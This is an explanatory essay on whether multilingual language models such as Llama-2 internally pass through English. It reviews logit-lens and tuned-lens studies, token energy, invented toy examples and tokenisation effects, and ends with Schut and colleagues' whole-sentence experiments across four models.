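# Do multilingual language models pass through English? Evidence from the logit lens and the tuned lens

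## How the logit lens works and what passing through English could mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on a very large collection of text, which for many models is mostly English. About 90% of the training text of Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, was English. Llama-2 can still complete sentences in French, Russian and Chinese, and it is not obvious how such a small share of training text in each language is enough for this.

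Multilingual models may rely on English. People can build systems that do this deliberately, by translating a question into English, answering it in English, and translating the answer back. This works well, and in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model does something similar unprompted, between reading its input and producing its output. This hypothetical step is called an English pivot. Many people already assume that it happens. Wendler and colleagues cite a 2023 article from the Estonian news service ERR, which claimed that the machine thinks in English and translates into Estonian at the last moment. If so, English vocabulary, grammar and metaphor could influence what a model writes in every other language.

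Most of the evidence comes from tools called lenses, which decode a model's intermediate layers into words. The simplest is the logit lens. A later version, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction at each layer. When researchers apply the logit lens to a model that is working on French or Chinese, English words often appear in the middle layers, before the right word in the other language. Researchers disagree about whether the English comes from the model or from the lens, and the two possibilities are hard to tell apart because of how the lens works.

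### From tokens to probabilities

A model processes text as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and GPT-2's has 50,257. A common English word is usually one token, while a word that is rarer or from a language with little training data often splits into several.

For each token in the text the model holds a vector, called the hidden state. In the smallest Llama-2 it is a list of 4,096 numbers and in the largest a list of 8,192. It begins as a fixed entry from a lookup table and then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the vector. With hₗ for the state as it enters layer l, the update is:

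hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here Fₗ is what layer l adds to the vector. It also depends on the states of earlier tokens, which the notation leaves out. Because layers only add to the vector, a layer can remove something only by adding its opposite. At first the vector represents the current token, but by the last layer it has to be good for predicting the next one.

To get a prediction from the final hidden state, the model first normalises (rescales) it, then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, and its dot product with the rescaled state is that token's score, or logit. A token scores high when its vector and the state point the same way. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities,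 so a token that scores 2 higher than another is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

Entropy summarizes the lens's output by measuring, in bits, how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and 1 bit when two tokens share it equally. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits, when every token is equally likely. If the entropy at a layer is close to 15 bits, the lens shows almost no preference for any token, English or otherwise.

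### Decoding a layer early

All hidden states have the same length, so nothing stops a researcher from feeding an early one to the machinery meant for the last. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make the relation explicit by unrolling the update above. In slightly simplified form:

final logits = U · Norm(hₗ + everything that layer l and the later layers add)

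logit lens = U · Norm(hₗ)

The logit lens is the model's own output formula with the remaining updates set to zero, an assumption that *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) also spells out. In a real model those updates are not zero, so a lens reading shows which token would come out if the model stopped at that layer. Training gives no reason to expect a sensible token, because it adjusts the unembedding to read only the last layer. For this reason *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, treats lens readings as evidence of what one can decode from a state, not as direct evidence of what causes the output.

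The technique got its name in 2020, when a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, published the post *interpreting GPT*. A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier Google model, had described essentially the same idea some months before. To show why the technique might have failed, nostalgebraist imagines a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that every layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. No information would be lost, but the unembedding would produce nonsense from every state except the last.

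Nostalgebraist gave two reasons why real models stay readable. The first is that each layer computes its input plus a correction, so leaving the vector alone is easy to learn, and the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer unless there is some reason to change them. The second is weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of a model's weights. The squares of ten changes of size 0.1 add up to a tenth of the square of one change of size 1, so training favours many small steps over one large one. Neither reason guarantees readability. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) notes in a short review that the architecture itself does not favour any particular set of axes. The lens also has a well-documented weakness at middle layers, where the English appears.

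The logit lens worked strikingly well on GPT-2. Nostalgebraist ran the largest version, which has 48 layers, on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3 and printed the top token at each layer. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register, and then better ones. For the word fragment "aut", the top token was "oreceptor" before it became the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it was "million" and later a comma, while the correct continuation was "billion". In most cases, the model's final prediction already ranked high by the middle layers.

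The input, however, disappeared from the decoded distribution almost immediately. After one layer, the distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input token. Readers objected that the measure used for this comparison was not a true distance, and an addendum softened the claim by noting that input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high among 50,000 tokens.

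In one test from the post, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that includes the words "say plasma" and later repeats the phrase up to the point where "plasma" should come again. GPT-2 predicted the word correctly, but under the lens it ranked low until the last few layers. To copy the word, GPT-2 must have carried it through the network in a form that the unembedding does not decode. Nostalgebraist therefore warns that the lens shows only part of what is going on. Likewise, if a middle-layer reading of a multilingual model shows no French, that is weak evidence that French is absent from the state. Belrose and colleagues found several other models on which the lens does worse, failing to produce plausible predictions over many layers.

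### An invented example with three coordinates

A toy model small enough to work out by hand makes the ambiguity plain. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that hidden states have only three coordinates. The first encodes a concept, with flowers on the positive side and tables on the negative. The second encodes language, negative for English and positive for Chinese. The third holds a note that the answer must be in Chinese. The vocabulary has three tokens:

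- "flower": (2, −1, 0)
- "花", the Chinese word for flower: (1, 2, 0)
- "table": (−2, −1, 0)

Leaving normalisation aside, a token's score is the sum of the products of matching coordinates in the state and the token's vector. Every token vector has a zero in the third place, so the note doesn't affect any token's score. The model must translate the French *fleur* into Chinese, and its state passes through three stages.

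| Stage | Hidden state | Scores: flower, 花, table | Logit lens reading | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 33% each | 1.6 bits |
| Middle | (2, 0, 1) | 4, 2, −4 | 88% flower, 12% 花 | 0.5 bits |
| Late | (2, 2, 1) | 2, 6, −6 | 98% 花, 2% flower | 0.1 bits |

The language coordinate of the middle state is zero, so nothing in that state is English, even though the table, read from top to bottom, looks as if the model turns *fleur* into "flower" and then translates that into Chinese. "Flower" ranks first because its vector extends further along the concept axis than the vector of "花" does, 2 against 1. It could still rank first if the state leaned towards Chinese. At (2, 0.5, 1) the lens gives "flower" 62%, and English keeps the lead until the language coordinate reaches two thirds.

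The early state already holds the instruction to answer in Chinese, but the lens returns an even split. Wendler and colleagues point out that in real models, too, the lens misses any part of a hidden state at right angles to all the token vectors, although later layers can still use that part.

### Three ways to read an English result

The most literal interpretation is that the model forms English words on the way to its answer. In the toy model, the middle state would then lie on the English side, say at (2, −1, 1), and the lens would give "flower" a probability of 99%. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) come close to this position in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. They conclude that models make key decisions in a space closest to English, whatever the input and output languages, and that for words that carry meaning, models first form representations close to English and then translate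 them.

If the model forms English words in its middle layers, any decent readout of those layers should detect them, including readouts that don't use the unembedding. Quirks of English vocabulary should also affect the output. For example, a model that translates the French *banque* into German through the string "bank" should sometimes produce *Ufer*, which means the bank of a river. Finally, replacing the English word in the middle layers with a different English word should change the final answer to match.

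Wendler and colleagues, who found English more probable than Chinese in the middle layers of Llama-2, prefer a different explanation. They suggest that these layers represent meaning in a concept space shared across languages, and that English tokens lie closer to it because the model was trained on much more English. The first version of the toy model works this way, and it resembles a three-dimensional sketch in their paper, with axes for language, concepts and everything else. They are willing to call English a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

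Other methods lend this some support. A cross-layer transcoder is a trained stand-in for part of a network that breaks its activity into separate features, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses such stand-ins to argue that all languages share a representation in the inner layers, with language-specific decoding later on. (Confusingly, that paper calls the shared representation a "pivot language", though it does not mean English.)

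If the model uses concepts shared across languages, its middle-layer states for *fleur*, *Blume* and "花" should be similar. Researchers should be able to move a concept from a run with one target language into a run with another, and to change the meaning of the output without changing its language. English's lead should shrink in models trained on less English. The English that appears should be a translation of the right answer, and its probability should rise only when the meaning becomes decodable.

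The English could also come from the readout. If we move "花" to (2, 1, 0) in the toy vocabulary, both words for flower are equally close to the concept, and they tie at 4 at the middle state (2, 0, 1). If we then give every English token a fixed bonus of 2 points because English tokens are common, the scores become 6, 4 and −2. The lens gives 88% "flower" and 12% "花", exactly as before, so this reading can't distinguish the two toy models.

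Real models have a similar bonus for frequent tokens, though not necessarily for English. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, traced it in GPT-2 and BERT to a bias vector in the final normalisation, which pushes every prediction towards common words. In BERT, at least, the hidden states were almost at right angles to that vector before it was added, so the preference comes from the readout rather than the states. When they deleted the vector from the smallest GPT-2, the gap between the model's average predictions and the word frequencies of its training text grew from 0.14 to 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence. In the largest GPT-2 it grew only from 0.14 to 0.17, so this mechanism weakens with size.

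Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a more general version in the unembedding matrix itself. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, a single direction d has the property that softmax(U · d) comes close to the frequency of each token in a large body of text. Any final state is then some multiple λ of d plus a remainder at right angles to it, and the probability of a token works out as:

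probability ∝ (token frequency)^λ × (contribution of the context)

λ sets how much weight frequency has, from 0 (none) to 1 (full weight). Liu and colleagues found that λ is high where the context is uninformative and falls as evidence accumulates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "flower" were a hundred times as common in the training text as "花". A λ of 0.43 would then give "flower" an advantage of 2 points, the same as the bonus above.

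However, it is an inference that a bias towards frequent tokens favours English ones, since neither team tested the effect of language. Liu and colleagues also define λ for the final prediction state, which leaves open how large it would be in the middle layers. A bias towards frequent tokens could favour "flower" over "花" once the state contains the concept, but by itself it would rank a comma above "flower", because the most frequent tokens are commas, full stops and articles.

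If the readout is responsible for the English, the amount of English should depend on the probe. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, find that the logit lens returns more English than other probes applied to the same hidden states, and they stress that the language of a state is inferred rather than observed. The readout account also predicts English where there is no meaning to express. In the toy model with the bonus, the empty early state (0, 0, 1) gives the two English tokens 47% each and "花" 6%. In the toy model with shared concepts, the same state splits the probability evenly. A large fixed bonus therefore looks unlikely in Llama-2, because Wendler and colleagues found that its early layers decode with an entropy of around 14 of the possible 15 bits. This test does not rule out a bonus that grows with depth.

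The accounts can be true together, and shared concepts and a biased readout differ only slightly. In the toy model, "flower" lies nearer to the concept because of its token vector, and token vectors are part of the readout. The two accounts differ in whether the advantage of English depends on the concept or applies to English tokens in general.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used the logit lens to add up the probability on English function words, which are grammatical words such as "of" and "the". With English as the starting language and Norwegian Nynorsk as the target, these words held 1.2% of the probability at layer 16, rose to 47% at layer 22 and fell back to 3% by layer 33. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at 5 to 10% until layer 23, then reached 38% at layer 24 and 97% by layer 33. A tilt towards common tokens easily explains the surge in English function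 words. Nearness to a concept does not, since a word like "of" does not translate any noun or verb in the answer.

But the same study also used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and records how the output changes. Patching does not use the lens, and it mostly reproduced the same order of layers, with the change at layer 16 well ahead of the one at layer 24. The study concludes that the middle layers default to English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script before they settle on the target. The patching result makes it less likely that this default is purely an artefact of the readout, and it fits a model that leans towards English before it has settled on a word. But all of these pairs start from English, so part of the default could come from the starting language, a possibility that prompts with no English remove.

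## Llama-2 completing single words

The study that started this line of research relies on such prompts. Wendler and colleagues presented it in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where it won an Outstanding Paper Award. Several other groups have since reused its prompts or scoring.

Llama-2 suits the question because Meta published the mix of languages in its training text. *MEXA* (2024), a study of how well English-centred models handle other languages, points out that few developers do this. English made up 89.70% of the text, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%, and Meta's table lists only the 27 languages above 0.005%. The figures come from an automatic language classifier, which also left a large "unknown" category that is partly program code. The training text had two trillion tokens, so 0.13% is still 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese, but there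 were about 690 tokens of English for each of them.

Wendler and colleagues tested all three sizes of the model, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 32, 40 and 80 layers.

### The prompts and the words

To connect a hidden state with a language, the experiment needed prompts whose next token is obvious and belongs to only one language. The token "an", for instance, is common in English, French and German, so finding it in a middle layer would not identify the language.

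Their translation prompts give four solved word pairs and leave a fifth open. One of them, which asks for the Chinese for *fleur*, ends like this (中文 means "Chinese"):

```
Français: "neige" - 中文: "雪"
Français: "montagne" - 中文: "山"
Français: "fleur" - 中文: "
```

The correct next token is "花". The repetition prompts have the same form with Chinese on both sides, so the model only has to copy "花" from earlier in the line. Each cloze prompt gives two solved examples and then a sentence with a blank. If the sentence describes something that grows in gardens and that people give as a gift, the model has to supply the word for "flower" in the language of the prompt.

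GPT-4 wrote the cloze sentences in English, and the translation service DeepL translated them into the other languages, so the Chinese versions may keep traces of English phrasing. But the translation prompts contain no sentences, so such traces can't explain the English stage that also appears with those prompts.

All the measurements come from the opening quotation mark at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the first token of the answer. At that position, the logit lens gives one distribution over the vocabulary for each layer. (Wendler and colleagues decided against the tuned lens because they expected its training to erase any English stage.) Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More from Less*, followed the same approach for tasks such as judging whether a product review is positive. They reasoned that obvious answers keep the entropy low and that fixed answers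 give researchers known words to look for. This makes the test narrow, and Wendler and colleagues themselves call their setting "toy-like".

The test set contains 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, from Llama-2's vocabulary. Each is one token long and has an English translation that is also one token long. Each word has one repetition prompt and one cloze prompt. The main translation results pool 353 prompts that translate into Chinese, 120 from German, 118 from French and 115 from Russian. The same Chinese answer can appear up to three times, so the 353 prompts are not fully independent.

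The team also ran every test with German, French and Russian as target languages. They translated the word list and dropped a word if DeepL had translated it differently on its own and inside its cloze sentence, or if it began with the same token as its English version. For example, *photographier* and "photograph" both begin with "photo". This left 115 Russian, 104 German and 56 French words. Russian uses a different alphabet, so its losses presumably come from inconsistent translations. French lost many more words, and most of those losses must come from spelling it shares with English.

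### The first-token score

With one-token words, scoring a language is simple: the lens gives a probability for "花" and another for "flower". But words in other languages often take several tokens, and the vocabulary usually offers more than one way to split even a short word. Wendler and colleagues therefore count every token that could begin the right word:

P(language) = sum of P(next token = t) over all tokens t in Start(w)

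Here w is the correct word in that language, and Start(w) is the set of tokens that could begin it, with or without a leading space. For "flower", the set includes "f", "fl", "flow" and the whole word. For "花", it contains the character's own token and the token for the first byte of its encoding, because Llama-2 can also spell out a character byte by byte. The scores for English and Chinese need not add to one, since much of the probability can lie on tokens that begin neither word.

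Counting short prefixes is a weakness of this measure. An "f" counts towards English whether the model goes on to produce "flower", "fruit" or "French". The first byte of "花" also counts towards Chinese, although some 4,000 other characters start with the same byte. Another problem is that English has more matching tokens than Chinese. If eight tokens can begin "flower" and two can begin "花", a flat distribution gives English four times the score of Chinese. However, eight tokens out of 32,000 hold only 0.025% of a flat distribution, which is too little to show up in a plot.

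So prefixes could distort the result only from the middle layers on, where the lens concentrates its probability on a few tokens. One such distortion would occur if a French answer and its English version began with the same token. Probability on that token would count for both languages, and a model that went straight to the French word would appear to pass through English. The filter for shared prefixes prevents this by dropping those words.

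The filter does not cover the source language. *Fleur* begins with "f" and "fl", just as "flower" does, so the score could indicate English even if the middle layers still represented only the French word. The word counts suggest that such overlaps are common, since 118 French words serve as sources for Chinese but at most 57 passed the filter as targets. Overlap of this kind does affect lens readings in other models. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of how translation develops during training, found that the more tokens the source and target words shared, the higher the log-probability of the correct translation in the top layers.

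Still, I would be surprised if prefixes created the English stage in Llama-2.

In the *fleur* example, the top token in the intermediate layers is the whole word "flower". Russian source words, which share no letters with English, produce the same pattern. Wendler and colleagues also report that the source language's score stays at zero throughout the translation task. By their formula, that score would include "f" and "fl" for *fleur*, so those tokens can have little probability. The prefixes may raise the English curves somewhat, but are unlikely to explain the curves' shape.

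Later studies changed the score. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, let each token count for at most one of the words they track, and they add synonyms from the multilingual dictionary BabelNet, so that *magasin* and *boutique* both count as French for "shop". *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) also sums over synonyms and applies a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) uses whichever form of a token is more probable, with or without a leading space. By contrast, Bayazit and colleagues keep words that share a prefix with English when they re-run the test on the smallest Llama-2, and English remains a strong competitor.

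### From English to Chinese across the layers

On the translation and cloze prompts, the Chinese results look alike in all three model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither "花" nor "flower" has noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English probability climbs steeply and later declines. The Chinese probability grows slowly, overtakes the English one and then jumps in the last five layers. Entropy drops when the English probability rises, then rebounds slightly as probability shifts from English to Chinese. The probabilities change in the same order when the target language is German, French or Russian.

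The scores cover only the right answer and its English version. To get an impression of the other tokens, Wendler and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map for German-to-Chinese translation in the 70B model. They defined the distance between a hidden state and a token as −log P, where P is the probability the lens assigns to the token, so more probable tokens are closer to the state. On this map, the hidden states pass through a cluster of English words before reaching a cluster of Chinese ones.

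The clusters suggest that a state which favours one English answer also favours other English words, including the answers to other prompts. That would indicate a biased readout rather than nearness to a concept, but the map is weak evidence. It shows lens probabilities as distances, so it includes any bias in the lens. An entropy of 1 or 2 bits also leaves little probability for English words other than the top few.

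For the same model, Wendler and colleagues divide the translation task into three phases, which they name after the space they think the hidden states occupy:

| Phase | Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Most probable under the lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input space | 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither language |
| Concept space | 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | the English word |
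| Output space | 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | the Chinese word |

An entropy of 14 bits is equivalent to an even choice among about 16,000 tokens, and 1 to 2 bits to an even choice among two to four. So the lens's output changes halfway through the network from nearly uninformative to a short list with the English answer at the top.

On their interpretation, the first 40 layers work out what the input means. They join the pieces of split words and combine words into larger units, but do not yet predict the next token. From layer 41 the state represents a concept, which lies nearest to its English tokens. The last ten layers turn the concept into a word of the target language. The team illustrates this with a sphere. The state starts at the north pole, at right angles to all tokens, which lie along the equator. It turns towards a concept such as sweetness, then moves along the equator to the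 Chinese word for "sweet".

### Token energy

The case for a concept space depends on the fourth column of the table. The logit lens ranks tokens, but it does not show how much of a hidden state has to do with tokens at all. Wendler and colleagues measure this with what they call token energy:

E(h)² = [ (1/v) · ‖Ûh‖² / ‖h‖² ] / [ (1/v²) · ‖ÛÛᵀ‖² ]

Here h is the hidden state, v is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and Û is the unembedding matrix with each token's vector rescaled to length 1. Double bars around a vector mean its length, and double bars around a matrix mean the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

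The formula divides one average squared cosine by another. The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the state and all token vectors, and the denominator is the average squared cosine between the token vectors themselves. A typical token vector therefore has an energy of about 100%, and a state at right angles to every token vector would have an energy of zero.

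In the 70B model, the token vectors span all 8,192 dimensions, so no state can be at right angles to all of them. But they fill those dimensions unevenly. A quarter of the principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) account for half of the variance, and 54% account for 80%. A state can therefore lie mostly in directions that few tokens use, where it has little effect on the scores.

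Token energy stays at around 20% until about layer 70, then climbs to 30% just as the lens's output switches from English to Chinese. Wendler and colleagues take the low value in the middle layers as a sign that the state holds much more than a word, including the context and the target language. They think token energy rises because the model discards whatever it no longer needs to predict the next token.

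Entropy collapses at layer 41 while energy does not change because the lens can predict a token confidently even when only a small part of the state points towards it. In the 70B model, a normalised state has a length of about 90, and a token vector has an average length of 1.52. Suppose a state has a cosine of 0.1 with "flower" and is at right angles to every other token. Then "flower" scores about 90 × 1.52 × 0.1, or nearly 14, and all other tokens score zero. The softmax gives "flower" a probability of about 97%, even though only 1% of the state's squared length points towards it. Token energy averages over 32,000 tokens, so a better match with one of them hardly changes it.

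### Does the geometry favour concepts over words?

Wendler and colleagues take these measurements as support for the view that the model pivots through concepts rather than English words. The low energy does rule out one crude kind of English pivot. If the model translated *fleur* into English and then started again from the finished word, the middle state would look like the output vector for "flower", and its energy would be close to 100%, far above the measured value.

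But the final layers are a more useful comparison. At layer 80 the model is about to output a specific Chinese word, yet energy is still only about 30%. A state can evidently encode a word and have low energy, so an energy of 20% in the middle layers does not rule out an English word there.

The invented model with three coordinates makes the same point in numbers. Suppose that its third coordinate, the note that no token vector uses, is much larger than before, 10 instead of 1, to stand for everything else that a real state holds:

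| State | Concept, language, note | Logit lens reading | Token energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle, concept without a language | (2, 0, 10) | 88% flower | 20% |
| Middle, English word | (2, −1, 10) | 99% flower | 20% |
| Late, Chinese word | (2, 2, 10) | 98% 花 | 29% |

The state with a bare concept and the state with an English word have the same energy, so we can't tell them apart by energy. The last row also raises a doubt about the explanation for the late rise. Energy goes from 20% to 29% although the note stays at 10, so nothing has been lost. Energy is a proportion, so it can rise either because the part of a state that matters for tokens grows or because the rest shrinks. A model that passed through English words would also need to keep the context and the target language until the end, so it should show much the same rise.

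Token energy also does not show when the state enters concept space. In the three-phase account, the state is largely at right angles to the tokens until layer 40 and then moves closer to them, but energy is the same before and after that layer. Only the entropy and the language scores change there, and both come from the logit lens. The claim that concepts lie closer to English also comes from the lens, because token energy averages over all tokens and does not separate languages.

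The geometry is therefore compatible with a concept space, but it is no stronger evidence for one than for English words stored alongside other information. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that they have a limited understanding of the concept space's structure across all its dimensions. Patching experiments such as those of Dumas and colleagues, which test how changing hidden states affects the output, are better suited to distinguishing the two accounts.

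### Repetition and the role of tokenisation

Copying a word requires no translation, so an English stage has no obvious use in the repetition task. It still appears with German, French and Russian words, although the target language's probability rises earlier than in the other two tasks. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model may need to understand the prompt in concept space before it can recognise that the task is to copy. The lens may also partly explain the English stage. Llama-2 could be carrying a German word in a form that the lens does not decode, as GPT-2 did with "plasma", while the lens decodes the word's meaning into English.

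Chinese is the exception. In the Chinese repetition task, the probability of "花" rises together with that of "flower" or even faster. The team attributes this to tokenisation. They had chosen only Chinese words that are a single token, while in the other languages most or many words consist of several. They argue that the detour through English seems less pronounced where the vocabulary has a token for the whole word. If they are right, languages with few tokens of their own are disadvantaged twice, because their words take more tokens to write and the model depends more on English to process them.

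An additional test on Estonian, which the team ran only on the 7B model, does not fit this explanation:

| Language | Words that are a single token | Repetition task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 139 of 139 (100%) | Chinese rises with English or ahead of it |
| French | 31 of 56 (55%) | English rises first |
| German | 45 of 104 (43%) | English rises first |
| Russian | 15 of 115 (13%) | English rises first |
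| Estonian | 1 of 99 (1%) | Estonian overtakes English in the intermediate layers |

Estonian behaves most like Chinese, even though it has the fewest single-token words and so should show the longest detour through English. One possible reason is that the score counts the first fragment of a word as the whole word. To copy an Estonian word, the model needs only to find a fragment of a few letters in the prompt and repeat it, which may not involve the word's meaning. Whatever the reason, whole-word tokens can't be the only way to avoid the English stage in a copying task.

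Tokenisation could also affect the comparison by limiting what the lens can display. Every English answer in the study is a single token, so English always has a vector for the whole word. The first token of Russian *цветок* ("flower") is a fragment that begins many unrelated words, so its vector is unlikely to be close to the concept of a flower. The lens might therefore show English even if the middle layers were neutral between the two languages, because only English has a token for the concept. The Chinese results are the most informative because the Chinese and English answers are both single tokens. English still comes first there in the translation and cloze tasks.

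In the other two tasks, Estonian mainly shows how the method behaves when a model barely knows a language. Llama-2 translates into Estonian much less reliably than into the other languages, but English still appears in the intermediate layers and Estonian only in the last ones. In the cloze task, the probability of the right Estonian word is 0% after the final layer, though it is slightly above zero in the intermediate layers, where the lens shows English. This small rise could come from Estonian and English words that begin with the same letters, in which case it would not be evidence about Estonian. Wendler and colleagues think that synonyms or cloze sentences written by people might improve the success rate on this task.

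The team also repeated the Chinese tests on Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer, and the results matched those for Llama-2. The English stage is therefore less likely to be specific to one model family. But Mistral-7B is also English-centred, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the English stage depends on how much English a model was trained on.

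## Whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin

Prompts with one right answer leave out most of what a model does when it writes. A sentence also needs verbs, articles and conjunctions, and it can usually continue in more than one way. Schut and colleagues let models write their own sentences in four languages and checked, word by word, whether an English counterpart appeared in earlier layers. They presented the study as a poster at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), gives a later and fuller account.

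The study covers four open models: Gemma-2-27b, with English as its one main training language, Mixtral-8x22B with five, Llama-3.1-70B with eight, and Aya-23-35B with 23. French and German are main training languages for every model except Gemma, but Dutch and Mandarin are only for Aya. These can't be all the languages in the training data, since Gemma also writes Mandarin.

The prompts come from LLM-Insight, a data set the team built around 72 words, ranging from "cat" and "bad" to "thermodynamics". Each word has ten prompts and ten full sentences in each language. GPT-4o wrote them and native speakers corrected them. A good prompt leaves the ending open. "She took a", for example, can continue with "bus" or "walk". The data set has 720 prompts per language, and each model generated 720 sentences, presumably in each language.

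### Matching a written word to an English one

Because the model chooses its own words, there is no fixed answer whose probability a researcher could track. Schut and colleagues instead take the top token that the logit lens gives at each layer and pick out the English words with a dictionary. GPT-4o then receives this list, the word that the model wrote and its context. It picks the closest English word and grades the match from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as passing through English. The instructions to GPT-4o include these Dutch examples:

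| Word written | Meaning | Closest decoded word | Grade | Counts as English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *bleek* | turned out | turned | 5 | yes |
| *waarop* | on which | how | 4 | yes |
| *vaas* | vase | vessel | 3 | no |
| *vrienden* | friends | families | 2 | no |
| *werd* | was | none | 1 | no |

The team checked 100 of the gradings by hand. That tests whether GPT-4o grades sensibly, but a match it correctly identifies can still be a coincidence. One match at any layer is enough, and these networks have dozens of layers. The lists also contain words related to other parts of the sentence. The list for *waarop* includes "manner", which translates the word before it, and the list for *vrienden* includes "weekend", which appears earlier in the sentence. Grading each word against the list for a different word would show how often matches arise by chance, but the paper reports no such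 baseline.

### A boat on a lake

The main example begins with the French prompt *Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'* ("The boat sailed smoothly on the"). Llama continues with *eau au calme du lac. Le soleil*, roughly "calm water of the lake. The sun". Schut and colleagues print the decoded tokens as a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token the model wrote, so the reader can follow one word through the network by reading down a column.

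The tokens in the early layers are hard to interpret, but from the middle layers onwards they become readable, and many are English. "Water", "lake" and "sun" appear in earlier layers than *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, whereas *du* and *le* appear without an English counterpart. The humanities scholar Jill Walker Rettberg, who discusses the grid in the blog post *do language models think in english*, also points out "river", "weather" and the place names "Ontario" and "Westbrook". The place names don't translate anything in the sentence, and she suggests that they appear because English texts connect them with lakes and boating. The middle layers seem to hold such loose associations along with candidates for the next word, which fits the idea that they represent a range of related meanings better than the idea that they contain a finished English draft.

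French grammar also limits how much of the word choice could happen in English. The article becomes *l'* only before a vowel or a silent h, so *eau* can follow it, but *lac* and *mer* ("sea") can't. The English words "water", "lake" and "sea" don't reflect this difference. If the middle layers select "water", either French spelling has already influenced the choice or the later layers can still overturn it. Gender has the same effect at *Le soleil*, because *le* rules out feminine nouns.

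A second example, in Dutch, is weaker evidence than it looks. For the prompt *Ze telen hun eigen* ("They grow their own"), Schut and colleagues list "fruit" among the words that Llama selects in English, but the Dutch word is also *fruit*. They also notice that "growing" appears several tokens before the model writes *kweken*, another verb for "grow", and suggest that the model may plan ahead in English. But "growing" could instead reflect *telen*, which is already in the prompt.

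Some decoded tokens have no visible connection to the text. While Llama was writing a Dutch sentence about a woman who likes shopping with her friends, the lens returned sexually explicit Dutch words. The reported frequency of explicit words in Llama is 18% for Dutch and 6% for English. A token can evidently rank first at some layer without being a step towards the word the model writes.

### Rates by model and language

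The table gives the share of written words that counted as passing through English, with a margin of about one percentage point for each language.

| Model | Main training languages | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-27b | 1 | 72% | 67% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 51% | 57% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
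| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 58% | 49% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

The averages are lower for models trained on more languages, and Schut and colleagues suggest that the additional languages are one reason. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama, which were both trained on plenty of French and German. They also suggest that smaller models rely on English more because they have less room for separate representations, but Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and a lower average. The differences within Llama are also hard to reconcile with the first explanation, because Dutch and Mandarin have lower rates than French and German, though only French and German are among its main languages. These results can't establish the cause, because the four models differ in many ways and each was graded on sentences it wrote itself.

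Shared spelling inflates some of the figures, so the paper's charts separately shade words such as "water", which is the same in Dutch. The paper counts no overlap between the English and German words in the data set, but its German list includes *Bank*, *Bus*, *Hand* and *Radio*, which differ from English only in the capital letter. More of the German results may therefore need shading. Shared spelling doesn't affect Mandarin, where the rates still run from 41% to 71%.

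As with the single-word prompts, tokenisation favours English, which needs only 1.2 to 1.4 tokens per target word, depending on the model. But word splitting does not explain why the rates differ. Gemma splits the non-English words least, at 1.4 to 1.6 tokens each, and has the highest rates. Mixtral splits every Mandarin target word, using 3.5 tokens on average compared with 2.2 for Dutch, yet the rate is 69% for both languages.

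### Function words

In Aya and Llama, nouns and verbs often pass through English, while prepositions, determiners and conjunctions seldom do. Schut and colleagues show the rates for each part of speech in bar charts, without giving figures in the text. They conclude that the models determine meaning in representations close to English and handle grammar in the language they are writing.

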